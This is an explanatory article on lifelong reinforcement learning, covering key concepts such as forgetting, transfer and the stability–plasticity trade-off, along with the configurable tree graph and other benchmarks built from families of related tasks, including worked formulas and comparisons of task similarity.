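# Testing lifelong reinforcement learning on families of related tasks, and comparing results across task configurations

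## What is lifelong reinforcement learning, and why is it tested on related tasks?

Lifelong reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a series of tasks by trial and error, keeps what it has learned, and uses it on later tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning deals with one task at a time. A program that has mastered one video game normally starts the next from scratch, and training the same neural network on the second game usually makes it lose its skill at the first. Many papers use the word "continual" instead of "lifelong". In *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) note that work called "lifelong" tends to stress adapting quickly to new tasks, while work called "continual" tends to stress preventing forgetting. They treat the two as one field because recent research increasingly pursues both aims.

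The choice of tasks determines what a test of lifelong reinforcement learning can measure. Some of the best-known early tests used sequences of unrelated Atari games. Several newer tests use families of related tasks, and some let the experimenter set how much the tasks have in common.

### Agents, states and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* acts in an *environment*. At each time step, the environment is in some *state* and the agent picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. The agent's rule for picking actions is its *policy*. The policy now usually comes from a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game or one trip through a maze.

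The standard formal model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) writes it as a tuple ⟨S, A, p, r, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. The transition function p gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward function r gives the reward for taking a in s. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected *return*, the discounted sum of future rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so an agent that can see the state needs no memory of how it got there.

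Often the agent receives only an *observation* of the state. If the observation leaves out relevant information, the problem is *partially observable*. In the Atari game Pong, for example, a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by feeding their network the last four frames together. Four frames are not enough in harder cases, such as a maze where two distant places look exactly alike, and the agent needs a longer memory.

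### Tasks, and what can change between them

A *task* is one decision problem with its own observations, transitions and rewards, all of which follow fixed rules while the agent works on it. Khetarpal and colleagues accordingly define a task as a single stationary MDP. From one task to the next, three things can change, and a maze makes all three easy to picture:

- The *rewards* change if the experimenter moves the goal to another room. The maze looks and works as before, but the best route is different.
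- The *observations* change if the experimenter repaints the walls. The old route still works, but the agent no longer recognises where it is.
- The *transitions* change if a door that used to open is now locked, or a corridor is longer.

Ben-Iwhiwhu, Nath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* that lifelong learning for classification, such as labelling photographs, mostly has to handle changes in the input alone. Khetarpal and colleagues also allow for changes in the actions available to the agent, but benchmarks commonly keep these actions fixed.

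A *task sequence*, which many papers call a curriculum, is the ordered list of tasks the agent trains on. The order matters in lifelong reinforcement learning, unlike in multi-task learning, where the agent has access to all the tasks throughout. Lifelong reinforcement learning also differs from transfer learning, where the agent carries knowledge from old tasks to a new one but nobody checks whether it can still do the old ones.

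Four terms describe how training on a sequence of tasks affects an agent. *Forgetting* is the loss of performance on a task after training has moved on to others. *Forward transfer* is the effect of earlier tasks on learning a new one; it is negative when the agent would have done better starting fresh. *Backward transfer* is the change in performance on an earlier task caused by learning a later one. *Plasticity* is a trained network's ability to keep learning.

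How much an agent should retain is debatable. Khetarpal and colleagues doubt that an agent should always have to perform well on every past task, and give the example of a person who learned tennis when young and plays badly decades later for lack of practice. Pan and colleagues observe that an agent with unlimited resources could meet this requirement by storing all its data and training a separate network for each task. The problem is therefore interesting only when memory and computation are limited.

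### Stability against plasticity

The more easily a network's weights change, the better it learns new tasks and the more it forgets old ones. This trade-off is called the *stability–plasticity dilemma*. *Same State, Different Task* (Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) shows how it arises, using an agent that starts in one of four connected rooms. The goal is in the room below in the first task and in the room to the left in the second, but the starting observation is the same in both. Training on the first task raises the network's estimate of the value of going down. Training on the second raises its estimate for going left and lowers its estimate for going down, and both estimates depend on the same weights. The agent forgets the first task if the weights can change freely, and never properly learns the second if they are held in place.

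Kessler and colleagues call this *interference* and distinguish it from forgetting, because better memory does not help when no single policy that sees only the observation can be best at both tasks. They demonstrated it with pictures of two handwritten digits. The first task was to name the digit at the top left, and the second was to name the one at the bottom right. A network with one output layer lost almost all of its performance on the first task, even with established methods for preventing forgetting. Giving each task its own *output head*, a separate last layer on top of shared layers, fixed this. The agent must then know which head to use. It either receives a signal with the *task identity* or works out the task itself, as Kessler and colleagues' agent did by trying out its heads and observing the reward.

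### The learners

Most systems in this field consist of an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and a mechanism on top of it that handles the sequence of tasks. Three algorithms often serve as the base. DQN (deep Q-network), from Mnih and colleagues, estimates the return that would follow each possible action, mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and trains on random samples of stored past steps. PPO (proximal policy optimization), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), adjusts the policy directly, with a clipped objective that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. SAC (soft actor-critic) suits continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, and trains the policy to keep its choices varied as well as to collect reward.

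The simplest way to handle a sequence of tasks is *fine-tuning*, which keeps training the same network on each new task without protecting what it learned on the old ones. Researchers use it mainly as a baseline. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered on earlier tasks, and the penalty is larger for weights that mattered more. *PackNet* trains on a task, prunes the network down to the weights that are important for it, and freezes those, so that later tasks can change only the rest. *Replay* keeps experience from earlier tasks and mixes it into later training. CLEAR is a widely used version of replay.

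With *modulating masks*, the network's weights stay fixed at their random starting values. For each task, the agent learns only a mask, a pattern that switches connections on or off. New masks never overwrite old ones, so the agent forgets nothing, but it must store one mask per task and know which to apply. Masks learned separately also transfer nothing from one task to the next, so Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues added a way of combining old masks when a new task begins. An experimenter who measured only forgetting would have no reason to improve the version without this combination, because it has perfect retention even though it has no forward transfer.

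### Why unrelated games are not enough

For several years, lifelong reinforcement learning was usually tested on a series of Atari games. *CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2021) traces this test from ten randomly selected games in 2017 to a fixed sequence of six, including Space Invaders, Krull and Ms. Pac-Man. The agent goes through the sequence five times, training on each game for 50 million frames per pass, for a total of 1.5 billion frames.

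Such a series of games is good at exposing forgetting, because the experimenter can retest the agent on earlier games after each stretch of training and see whether its scores have dropped. Transfer is harder to measure this way. *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016) describes the games as differing in visuals, controls and strategy, with "no discernible overlap, even at a conceptual level" between some pairs. If learning Space Invaders does not help an agent learn Krull, the experimenter cannot tell from the score whether the agent is unable to reuse knowledge or there was nothing to reuse. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) gave this lack of overlap as a reason to build their robot-arm benchmark, *Continual World*, from related tasks.

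Powers and colleagues tested five learners on a sequence of Atari games and found that they differed clearly in forgetting but hardly at all in transfer. Forgetting scores ran from 0.7 for EWC to 5.6 for IMPALA, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm with no protection against forgetting, while transfer scores ran only from −0.1 to 0.8. On 15 navigation tasks from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon levels that share the same graphics, IMPALA scored 2.8 for forgetting and 4.3 for transfer, compared with 0.2 for transfer on Atari. Task similarity is probably not the whole explanation, because the MiniHack sequence is longer and some of its training tasks share a test level, which pushes the transfer score up. The transfer score is also strict, since it measures how well an agent does on a task before any training on it.

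A less demanding measure compares the score an agent reaches on a new game after training with that of an agent that learned only that game. By this measure, Atari does allow some transfer. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) found in *Progress & Compress* that a fine-tuned network reached 117% of the single-game score after one earlier game and 125% after two, though the advantage had gone by the fifth game (98%). EWC, the method that forgot least in Powers and colleagues' Atari runs, reached only 49 to 57% in its two versions. This illustrates the stability–plasticity dilemma, in which protecting old skills makes new ones harder to learn. Wołczyk and colleagues describe methods that limit plasticity as "choking the further learning process".

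*AFEC* (2021) reports the opposite result for fine-tuning on Atari. In a sequence of eight randomly selected games, fresh networks scored between 1.44 and 2.16 times as high as fine-tuned ones. The proposed explanation, that the best policies for the games may differ too much, is plausible, but nobody had a measure of how much the games in either study shared, so the disagreement is hard to resolve. Atari is also an easy test of retention in one respect because, as Kessler and colleagues note, each game looks different. A network can therefore tell from the screen which behaviour to produce, and the conflict in the four rooms example rarely comes up.

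Schwarz and colleagues also trained their agents on a set of related tasks, eight 3D mazes that differed in layout. This time every method showed positive transfer to the last maze, though the online version of EWC gained less than fine-tuning did. The Atari results alone would suggest that EWC ruins the learning of new tasks, but on the mazes it only gave up part of the benefit of earlier training. The greater similarity among the mazes is the most obvious explanation, but mazes and Atari games also differ in many other ways.

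An experimenter therefore wants to set how similar the tasks are, not just pick tasks that seem alike. Suppose two tasks share their observations and transitions and differ only in where the reward lies. The experimenter can then identify the source of a gain on the second task, because they know what could be learned from the first. Next, they can change the observations too, keep everything else the same, and measure how much of the gain remains. Commercial video games don't allow this control, but the configurable tree graph (CT-graph) does. Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *The configurable tree graph (CT-graph)* and recommend task sequences with shared parts for this purpose. They write that tasks that differ in every respect can test for forgetting, but not for the use of old knowledge on new tasks.

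### An adjustable test is many tests

The freedom to set the tasks makes results harder to compare. Even with a fixed list of games, the order can vary. The range from 1.44 to 2.16 in *AFEC* comes from three orderings of the sequence, with five runs of each, so some of the spread may be due to chance and some to order. Eight games can be ordered in 40,320 ways. In an adjustable environment, researchers also choose the number of tasks, which parts of them change and by how much, how long the agent trains, and whether it is told which task it is on. Each combination of these choices is a separate *configuration*, and a method that does well on one may do badly on another.

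Soltoggio and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their environment, the CT-graph, is not a single reference benchmark, and that experimenters can compare algorithms "only if they are tested on the same configurations". One paper may use CT-graph tasks that differ only in their goal while another uses tasks that share nothing, so the worse method may get the higher score.

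## How can one environment generate many tasks of known similarity?

The CT-graph is a maze shaped like a tree. The agent starts at the root, picks a branch at each fork and finishes at a tip. Only one tip holds the reward. Because the rules are simple, an experimenter can calculate the maze's size, the length of a trip and how often an agent acting at random will find the reward before training anything. The experimenter can also list the correct actions that two tasks share.

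Soltoggio and colleagues took the idea partly from the T-maze used in animal experiments, where a rat walks up a corridor and turns left or right for food. Several T-junctions in a row make a longer sequence to learn. If the junctions look alike, the rat also has to remember which ones it has passed.

### The rules of the maze

The CT-graph has five types of state:

- The *home state* is the root, where every episode starts. Any action leads to the first wait state.
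- A *wait state* is like a stretch of corridor. Only the wait action, A0, takes the agent forward, and any other action leads to the fail state.
- A *decision state* is a fork with b branches. The actions A1 to Ab each lead down a different branch, and A0 leads to the fail state.
- An *end state* is a tip of the tree. The episode ends there, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere.
- The *fail state* ends the episode, and the agent goes back to the home state.

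A wait state comes before and after every decision state, so the agent alternates between the two on its way down. It has b + 1 actions in every state. An agent that has learned when to wait and when to turn, but not which way to turn, follows what Soltoggio and colleagues call a *navigation policy*. It always reaches an end state, but usually the wrong one.

The experimenter chooses the settings in a configuration file. The branching factor b (at least 2) is the number of branches at each fork, and the depth d (at least 1) is the number of forks between the home state and an end state. The wait probability p is the chance that the agent stays where it is after correctly choosing A0 in a wait state, so a p above 0 makes corridor lengths random. This p is a single number, unlike the transition function p in the definition of an MDP. The observation sets hold the images for each type of state,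 and a rule picks which one the agent sees in a given state. The last setting is the reward function.

The standard reward function is a needle in a haystack, because a near miss earns as little as a bad one. A softer alternative pays partial rewards at the other end states and makes early mistakes cost more than late ones. With two forks and two branches, a wrong second turn earns 2/3, a wrong first turn earns 1/3 and two wrong turns earn nothing. (These figures use one weight per fork; the printed formula has one weight too many.)

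The experimenter can also add a penalty for failing or make the reward noisy. In 2023, Soltoggio and colleagues expected existing algorithms to fail with noisy rewards on all but very small graphs, of depth 1 or 2. A few low rewards at the end states can teach an agent to avoid them.

### Calculating size and difficulty

Four formulas describe a graph with a single goal:

- Number of states: 2(1 + b + b² + … + b^d) + 2
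- Mean number of steps from the home state to an end state: (d + 1)/(1 − p) + (d + 1)
- Chance that an agent acting at random finds the reward in one episode: (b + 1) × [(1 − p) / ((b + 1)(b + 1 − p))]^(d + 1)
- The same chance for an agent that can navigate but guesses at the forks: 1/b^d

The first formula counts 1 + b + … + b^d wait states and the same number of decision and end states combined. The final 2 are the home and fail states. In the second formula, the agent passes through d + 1 wait states, each taking 1/(1 − p) steps on average. It also spends one step in the home state and one at each of the d forks.

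The third formula multiplies a random agent's chances of getting through d forks and d + 1 wait states without failing. At a fork, the agent picks the right action with probability 1/(b + 1). In a wait state, it has to pick A0, and pick it again each time it stays put, so it gets out without failing with probability (1 − p)/(b + 1 − p). Soltoggio and colleagues get the same result by summing over every possible episode length.

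With b = 2, d = 2 and p = 0, the environment has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 wait states, 1 + 2 = 3 decision states, 4 end states, a home state and a fail state, for a total of 16. The agent takes 6 steps to reach an end state, leaving in turn the home state, a wait state, a decision state, a second wait state, a second decision state and a third wait state. The step from the home state always succeeds. The other five each require one particular action out of three, so a random agent succeeds with probability 1/3⁵, or 1/243.

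An agent that can navigate succeeds once in 4 episodes. If it also remembers which ends it has tried and never repeats one, it needs (b^d + 1)/2 episodes on average to succeed, which is 2.5 here.

The random agent's chance in this case is 1/243, as the equation in Soltoggio and colleagues' paper shows. Their text gives it as 1/32, or 1/2⁵, which would be correct if the agent had two actions to choose from instead of three. Figures in other papers match the equation. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues give 1/3⁷, or 1/2,187, for depth 3. *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2025) gives about 7.74 × 10⁻⁹, or 1/3¹⁷, for depth 8.

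*Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used the same small graph and gave every state its own image, so its settings provide a check on the number of states. It used 16 images, reserving images 2 to 8 for wait states, 9 to 11 for decision states and 12 to 15 for end states. These ranges match the 7, 3 and 4 states above and leave two images for the home and fail states.

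Difficulty rises quickly with p and d. Raising p from 0 to 0.9 in the small graph doesn't change its 16 states and 4 goals, but the average trip grows from 6 steps to 33 and the random agent's chance falls to 1 in 83,349. With p = 0.99, the average trip takes 303 steps. A graph with two branches, depth 16 and p = 0.5 has 262,144 states and 65,536 goals, and a random agent's chance is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰.

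The chance for an agent that can navigate does not depend on p, so it is still 1 in 4 in the small graph with p = 0.9. Most of the difficulty in that graph is learning when to wait and when to turn, and an agent can reuse this skill across tasks.

### Three ways to make a new task

The CT-graph allows all three of the changes that can separate one task from another: in rewards, in observations and in transitions.

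The simplest way to generate many tasks from one environment is to move the reward. A graph with branching factor b and depth d has b^d end states, so it gives b^d tasks, each with the reward at a different end state. The rule for wait states stays the same across tasks, but the correct turns differ. Soltoggio and colleagues call such tasks adversarial because no single policy can solve two of them. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues built their CT8 sequence this way, using the eight end states of a graph with branching factor 2 and depth 3.

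The experimenter can change the observations by picking other images from the same collection or by generating a new collection with a different seed. The software makes each image from a random 4 × 4 grid with three possible values per cell, then enlarges and rotates it to produce a 12 × 12 pixel image. It can also add noise and a slight rotation each time the agent sees the image, so that the agent has to learn a class of pictures rather than one exact pattern. About 129 million different images are possible. In *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks* (2023), changing the image seed turned a graph with four goals into a set of 16 tasks.

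Changing the graph itself alters the transitions. A graph of depth 3 needs a longer sequence of actions than one of depth 2. The CT12 sequence, also from Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, alternates between the four goals of a depth-2 graph and the eight goals of a depth-3 graph until the depth-2 goals run out. Changing the branching factor b is more awkward because it also changes the number of actions and therefore the size of the network's output. All of their CT-graph sequences use b = 2.

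A change to the transitions can also be very small. Soltoggio and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on detecting task changes in which two graphs differed by a single variation in the transitions. This made the switch between them hard to detect.

### Three ways to make tasks similar

Soltoggio and colleagues suggest three ways to build some overlap into a task sequence.

The first is to keep the graph and its images and move only the goal. They recommend doing this with a version of the graph in which all wait states share one image. An agent that learns on the first task to choose A0 whenever that image appears can use the rule on every later task. If it also learns never to choose A0 at a fork, it can already navigate the graph. In the small graph above, the two rules together raise its chance of finding a new goal in one episode from 1/243 to 1/4.

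Tasks overlap more when their goals are closer together in the tree. Two goals on the same side of the tree share the first turn as well as the rule for wait states, and two goals that branch from the same final fork share every turn except the last.

The remaining method makes the graph deeper from task to task. A depth-3 graph contains a depth-2 graph, and the experimenter can place the shallower goal on the path to the deeper one, so that the solution to the first task is the beginning of the solution to the second. Two different goals in one graph always require different turns at some fork. This method has the advantage over the other two that its tasks need not conflict anywhere, because the deeper task only adds steps to the end of a known path.

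*How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (Nath, D'Souza et al., 2026) combines growing depth with changes of image. Its CT28 sequence has four families of tasks, each with its own images and seven tasks of depth 2 to 8. Within a family, each task's solution is the start of the solution to the next deeper task, and the images along the shared part of the path stay the same. The agent trains on all four families at one depth before moving to the next depth. When it reaches a depth-8 task, it has already trained on 24 to 27 others, only six of them from the same family. It therefore has to find the useful knowledge among a larger amount that is mostly irrelevant.

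Greater depth makes the reward much harder to find by chance. At depth 8 with p = 0, a random agent finds it about once in 129 million episodes. An agent that keeps its depth-7 solution and acts at random only in the two states that the longer path adds, a fork and a wait state, succeeds once in 9 episodes. An agent that cannot reuse earlier solutions has almost no chance of learning the deepest tasks by random exploration, so success on them is good evidence of transfer.

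### What the agent sees

The same maze can be easy or very hard depending on how its states look. Soltoggio and colleagues describe three main versions:

- In the *fully observable* graph, every decision state and every wait state has its own image, so the agent always knows where it is.
- In the *surjective* graph, there is one image for each type of state. All forks look the same, and so do all wait states. The name comes from the mathematical term for the mapping from states to images, which here sends many states to one image.
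- In the *confounding* graph, all forks look the same, but each wait state shows an image drawn at random from a large set. The agent has to pick out the one image that matters from a stream of distractions.

An agent without memory cannot fully solve the surjective graph. With two forks that look identical, it has to treat both the same way. It can learn to go left twice or right twice, which covers two of the four goals. For the other two, the best it can do is choose at random at each fork, which succeeds a quarter of the time. An agent that remembers how many forks it has passed can reach all four goals.

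Memory alone is less useful in the confounding graph. If the waits also vary randomly in length, two trips along the same path rarely produce the same series of images. The agent has to learn to ignore most of what it sees, like a driver who passes the same speed-limit signs on many roads.

In a harder version, every type of state, including the forks, has several possible images, and the agent must learn which images belong to which type. Soltoggio and colleagues consider this realistic only if the images within a type resemble each other, and the standard images do not.

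Five presets fix common combinations of settings. All of them have b = 2, and the last two columns below follow from the formulas.

| Preset | d | p | Images at forks | Images in wait states | Mean steps to an end | Random agent's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-FO-B1 | 2 | 0 | all different | all different | 6 | 1 in 243 |
| CT-FO-B2 | 3 | 0.5 | all different | all different | 12 | 1 in 16,875 |
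| CT-SU-B1 | 2 | 0 | one for all | one for all | 6 | 1 in 243 |
| CT-CO-B1 | 2 | 0 | one for all | any of 100 | 6 | 1 in 243 |
| CT-POSR-B1 | 2 | 0.5 | one for all | one for all | 9 | 1 in 1,125 |

FO stands for fully observable, SU for surjective, CO for confounding and POSR for partially observable with sparse reward. The text of the CT-graph paper repeats the mistaken 1/32 for all three presets with p = 0. It also gives 11 steps for CT-FO-B2, but its formula gives 12.

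CT-FO-B1, CT-SU-B1 and CT-CO-B1 have identical numbers in the table but demand quite different abilities. The formulas measure how large the maze is and how rare the reward is, but not how hard it is for an agent to work out its own location. Soltoggio and colleagues recommend CT-FO-B1 for debugging and the other two for testing agents with memory.

The presets with p = 0 have a weakness as tests of perception, as Soltoggio and colleagues point out. Every trip takes exactly six steps, so an agent that can count its steps can ignore the images and repeat a fixed series of actions. Setting p above 0 prevents this. CT-POSR-B1 does so for the surjective graph, but none of the five presets combines the confounding graph with a p above 0.

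Researchers have used settings well outside the presets. *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems* (2020) used surjective graphs with depths of 2 and 3 and goals that moved. Three methods designed for fast adaptation failed to solve all the tasks, while a network with evolved memory units solved them. The hardest graph in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Modulated Hebbian plus Q Network Architecture* (2019) was a confounding graph with p = 0.9 and 500 images. DQN and several other standard algorithms did poorly or failed completely on that study's most complex graphs, though the study's own algorithm was designed for such conditions.

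In their lifelong-learning tests, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues gave each fork a different image and all wait states the same image. The agent can solve such a graph without memory and can use one rule in all the wait states, whatever the goal.

### How similar are two goals?

Soltoggio and colleagues list task similarity in the CT-graph as "defined and measurable", but they give formulas for size and sparsity and not for similarity. For tasks that differ only in their goal, one can count the correct actions they share. The following count is an illustration that is not from their paper.

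A graph with two branches at each fork and a depth of 3 has eight goals, each named by the turns that lead to it, from LLL (left, left, left) to RRR. It has seven forks, with one at the top, two below it and four below those, and each path passes through three of them. In the first case, every fork has its own image.

The routes to LLL and LLR pass through the same three forks, taking the same turn at the first two and opposite turns at the third. The routes to LLL and LRL share the first turn and split at the second fork. After that they pass through different forks, so they can no longer conflict. The routes to LLL and RLL split at the first fork and share no turns. Of the 28 pairs of goals, 4 share two turns, 8 share one and 16 share none.

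Every pair of goals requires opposite turns at exactly one fork, where the two paths part. Moving two goals closer together gives the agent more to reuse but does not remove this conflict.

If all forks look alike and the agent remembers only how many it has passed, it can no longer distinguish the second fork on the left from the second fork on the right. The similarity of two goals then depends on whether they require the same turn at the first, second and third forks, whichever part of the tree the agent is in. The table compares LLL with each of the other goals.

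| Goal | Forks look different: same turns | Forks look different: opposite turns | Forks look alike: same turns | Forks look alike: opposite turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| LRL | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| LRR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| RLL | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| RLR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| RRL | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| RRR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

RLL's similarity to LLL changes the most. RLL is among the goals least similar to LLL when the forks look different, and among the most similar when they look alike, even though the maze and the goals stay the same. The number of conflicts now also varies, from one to three.

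The number of conflicts also depends on what the agent remembers. If it remembers its own turns, it can tell the forks apart, and each pair of goals again has only one conflict. If it remembers nothing, it must turn the same way at every fork, so it can reliably reach only LLL and RRR.

The similarity between tasks also depends on the images in the wait states. Each path in this graph passes through four wait states. If they all share one image, the agent can reuse its rule at all four, whatever the new goal. If every wait state has its own image, an agent that has learned LLL will recognise three of the four on the way to LLR, two on the way to LRL and only the first on the way to RLL. Readers therefore need to know the observation settings to judge how similar the tasks are, even when the tasks are described as "eight tasks that differ only in their goal".

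There is some evidence that trained networks follow this pattern. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues took an agent that had learned three CT8 tasks, combined its old masks with a new one, and checked which actions it preferred at the start of the fourth task. Its preferences were right in all the wait states but clearly wrong at the second and third forks.

If the tasks use the goals from left to right, the count predicts this result. The fourth goal is LRR, and the earlier ones are LLL, LLR and LRL. All four start with a left turn. At the second fork, LRR requires a right turn, but two of the three earlier goals require a left. LRL is the only earlier goal that reaches the same third fork, where it requires a left turn and LRR requires a right.

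This comparison is a modest test because it covers only the actions along the best path of one new task. The count cannot show whether a larger overlap leads to faster learning.

### Limits of the design

Some of the simplifications that make the CT-graph easy to analyse also restrict what it can test. Its actions are discrete, so it is poorly suited to algorithms that produce continuous outputs, such as those that control a robot arm. The agent cannot go back up the tree, so one wrong turn puts the goal out of reach for the rest of the episode. The environment therefore cannot test whether an agent notices a mistake and recovers from it. Each goal also has only one best path, while many other environments have several equally good ones.

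Soltoggio and colleagues also name the standard images as a limitation. They designed the images to be equally different from each other, so when every state has its own image, an agent gains nothing by treating similar-looking states in similar ways. The CT-graph may therefore not fully test the ability to generalise from familiar inputs to similar ones, which is one of the main strengths of neural networks. Adding a lot of noise to the images partly compensates for this.

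This also limits control over similarity. An experimenter can choose how many images two tasks share, but the standard software cannot make one task's images look somewhat like another's.

Soltoggio and colleagues did not use photographs or handwritten digits, although these would be more realistic. Such images come in a fixed number of classes, which makes it harder to build large graphs automatically, and the experimenter cannot control how similar the classes are. They add that a CT-graph with other images would have different properties, and its results would be difficult to compare with those from the standard version.

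## How do other benchmarks build their families of related tasks?

In the CT-graph, an experimenter can count the correct actions that two tasks share before training an agent on either. Most other benchmarks use richer tasks, such as moving objects with a robot arm or staying alive in a 3D shooter, and it is harder to say what these have in common. Researchers can sometimes tell which parts two tasks share from how the tasks were designed. Otherwise, they have to train agents and measure the effect.

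### Choosing tasks from a catalogue

Wołczyk and colleagues built Continual World from Meta-World, a catalogue of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. In every task, the agent receives 12 numbers, which give the positions of the gripper and the relevant objects, and returns 4 numbers that move the arm and the gripper. Because this format never changes, one network can train on all the tasks.

The team looked for tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard to learn in one million steps. They used measurements of transfer between pairs of tasks to choose ten and put them in order, aiming for a wide mix of high and low transfer. The resulting sequence, CW10, starts with hammer, push wall, faucet close, push back and stick pull. The other five tasks are handle press side, push, shelf place, window close and peg unplug side, in that order. CW20 runs through CW10 twice. There are also sequences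 of three tasks for quick experiments.

An experimenter can pick other tasks from the catalogue or change their order, but has no setting that makes two tasks slightly more alike. Task names aren't a reliable guide to similarity either. Wołczyk and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that "semantic similarity does not typically lead to transfer", so they measured transfer directly. They used one algorithm, SAC, and one network design, so another learner might benefit from different pairs. CW20's last ten tasks repeat its first ten in the same order, and this is the only similarity anyone can know without training.

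The 12 numbers also do not identify the task, so Wołczyk and colleagues give each task its own output head.

Continual Bench, a newer benchmark, also reuses building blocks from Meta-World's tasks but makes the world behave the same way throughout, according to *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2025). This should remove one source of difference between tasks, though it does not measure the differences that remain.

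CORA takes its tasks from several existing collections. Powers and colleagues reused the six Atari games of earlier studies and added six games from Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. They chose the same Procgen games as a study of generalisation and kept the order in which Procgen's designers had listed them. They also kept the designers' order for the 15 MiniHack tasks, leaving out those that need long memory or deep exploration. They say they did not tune the task order, so any pattern of similarity in these three sequences is accidental.

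The Procgen and MiniHack tasks also vary between training and testing. In Procgen, the agent trains on 200 levels of each game and is tested on the full range of levels the game can generate. In MiniHack, it trains on an easier version of a task and is tested on a harder one. A low score on an earlier task can therefore mean that the agent has forgotten the task or never learned to handle unfamiliar levels.

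### Changing one factor at a time

CORA's remaining part, CHORES, gives the experimenter more control. It consists of four sequences of household tasks in a realistic home simulator with 30 layouts each of bedrooms, living rooms, kitchens and bathrooms. One sequence changes the room, another changes the type of task, and a third changes the object the agent handles. The fourth combines these changes and tests the agent on situations it has not seen. The agent always receives a picture of the goal, so it doesn't have to guess what to do.

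Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, used a similar idea for a robot arm. They made three suites of ten tasks:

- In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate. There are two identical bowls, and it has to pick the right one by its position.
- In LIBERO-Object, it always picks up an object and puts it somewhere, but the object is new each time.
- In LIBERO-Goal, the objects and their positions stay the same and only the goal changes.

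The change between tasks in LIBERO-Goal is the closest to moving the reward in the CT-graph. A fourth suite, LIBERO-100, mixes all three kinds of change in 90 short tasks and 10 long ones, bringing the benchmark to 130 tasks.

All of these tasks come from a generator that could produce many more. It starts with sentence templates, such as "Open ...", that Liu and colleagues extracted from descriptions of everyday human activities. It fills in a template with objects from the simulator, chooses a matching scene and starting positions, and writes the goal as a set of conditions, for example that the bowl is in the drawer. The robot's possible actions and the physics are the same in every task.

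LIBERO's agents learn by imitating 50 human demonstrations of each task, so it is not strictly a test of reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues chose imitation because they considered trial and error too difficult when the only reward comes at the end of a task. The suites are still a useful model of how to isolate a change, but the scores are weak evidence of how agents learn by exploring.

*COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023) separates changes in appearance from changes in objective, using scenarios built on the engine of the video game Doom. Its *cross-domain* sequences keep one scenario, in which the agent hunts enemies, and vary the wall textures, the enemies and the height of the agent's view. Its *cross-objective* sequences switch between eight scenarios, whose objectives include delivering weapons, hiding from enemies and staying on platforms surrounded by lava.

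Both types of sequence come in lengths of 4, 8 and 16, and the longest repeats the eight tasks. An extra sequence has harder versions of the eight scenarios. In the lava scenario, for instance, platforms cover 5% of the floor instead of 30%.

The cross-domain and cross-objective tasks do not fully separate changes in the view from changes in the goal. Some cross-domain tasks add obstacles that block the agent's way, which changes the transitions as well as the view. The cross-objective tasks change the scenery and the rules along with the goal, and the same action makes the agent jump in one scenario, run in another and attack in a third. So if an agent does worse on a cross-objective sequence than on a cross-domain one, the new objectives are only one possible reason.

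Knowing which factor changed also isn't enough to know how large the change was. Liu and colleagues' results hint at this. They trained two networks with replay, one that processes images with a convolutional network (ResNet-T) and one that uses a vision transformer (ViT-T). ResNet-T forgot more on the object suite than on the spatial suite (forgetting scores of 0.43 and 0.27), while ViT-T forgot about the same amount on both (0.28 and 0.29), so a new object may be a bigger change for one network than for another.

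### Combining parts

Mendez, Hussing and colleagues (2022), in *CompoSuite*, made robot tasks from interchangeable parts. Each task combines a robot arm, an object, an obstacle and an objective. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025), a recent study that uses the benchmark, lists the options:

- **Robot arm:** IIWA, Jaco, Panda or Gen3
- **Object:** box, dumbbell, plate or hollow box
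- **Obstacle:** none, a wall blocking the object, a doorway near the object or a wall blocking the goal
- **Objective:** pick and place, push, place on a shelf or drop in a trash can

CompoSuite builds each task from four parts, with four options for each part, which makes 256 tasks. The number of parts that two different tasks share, from 0 to 3, can serve as a measure of their similarity. *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a follow-up to CompoSuite, names this "clear notion of task relatedness" as an advantage of such environments.

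For any given task, 12 others share three parts with it, 54 share two, 108 share one and 81 share none, so two tasks picked at random share about one part on average. An experimenter who wants closely related tasks can order all 256 so that each differs from the one before in a single part. A set of tasks in which no two share a part can have at most four tasks, because each part has only four options.

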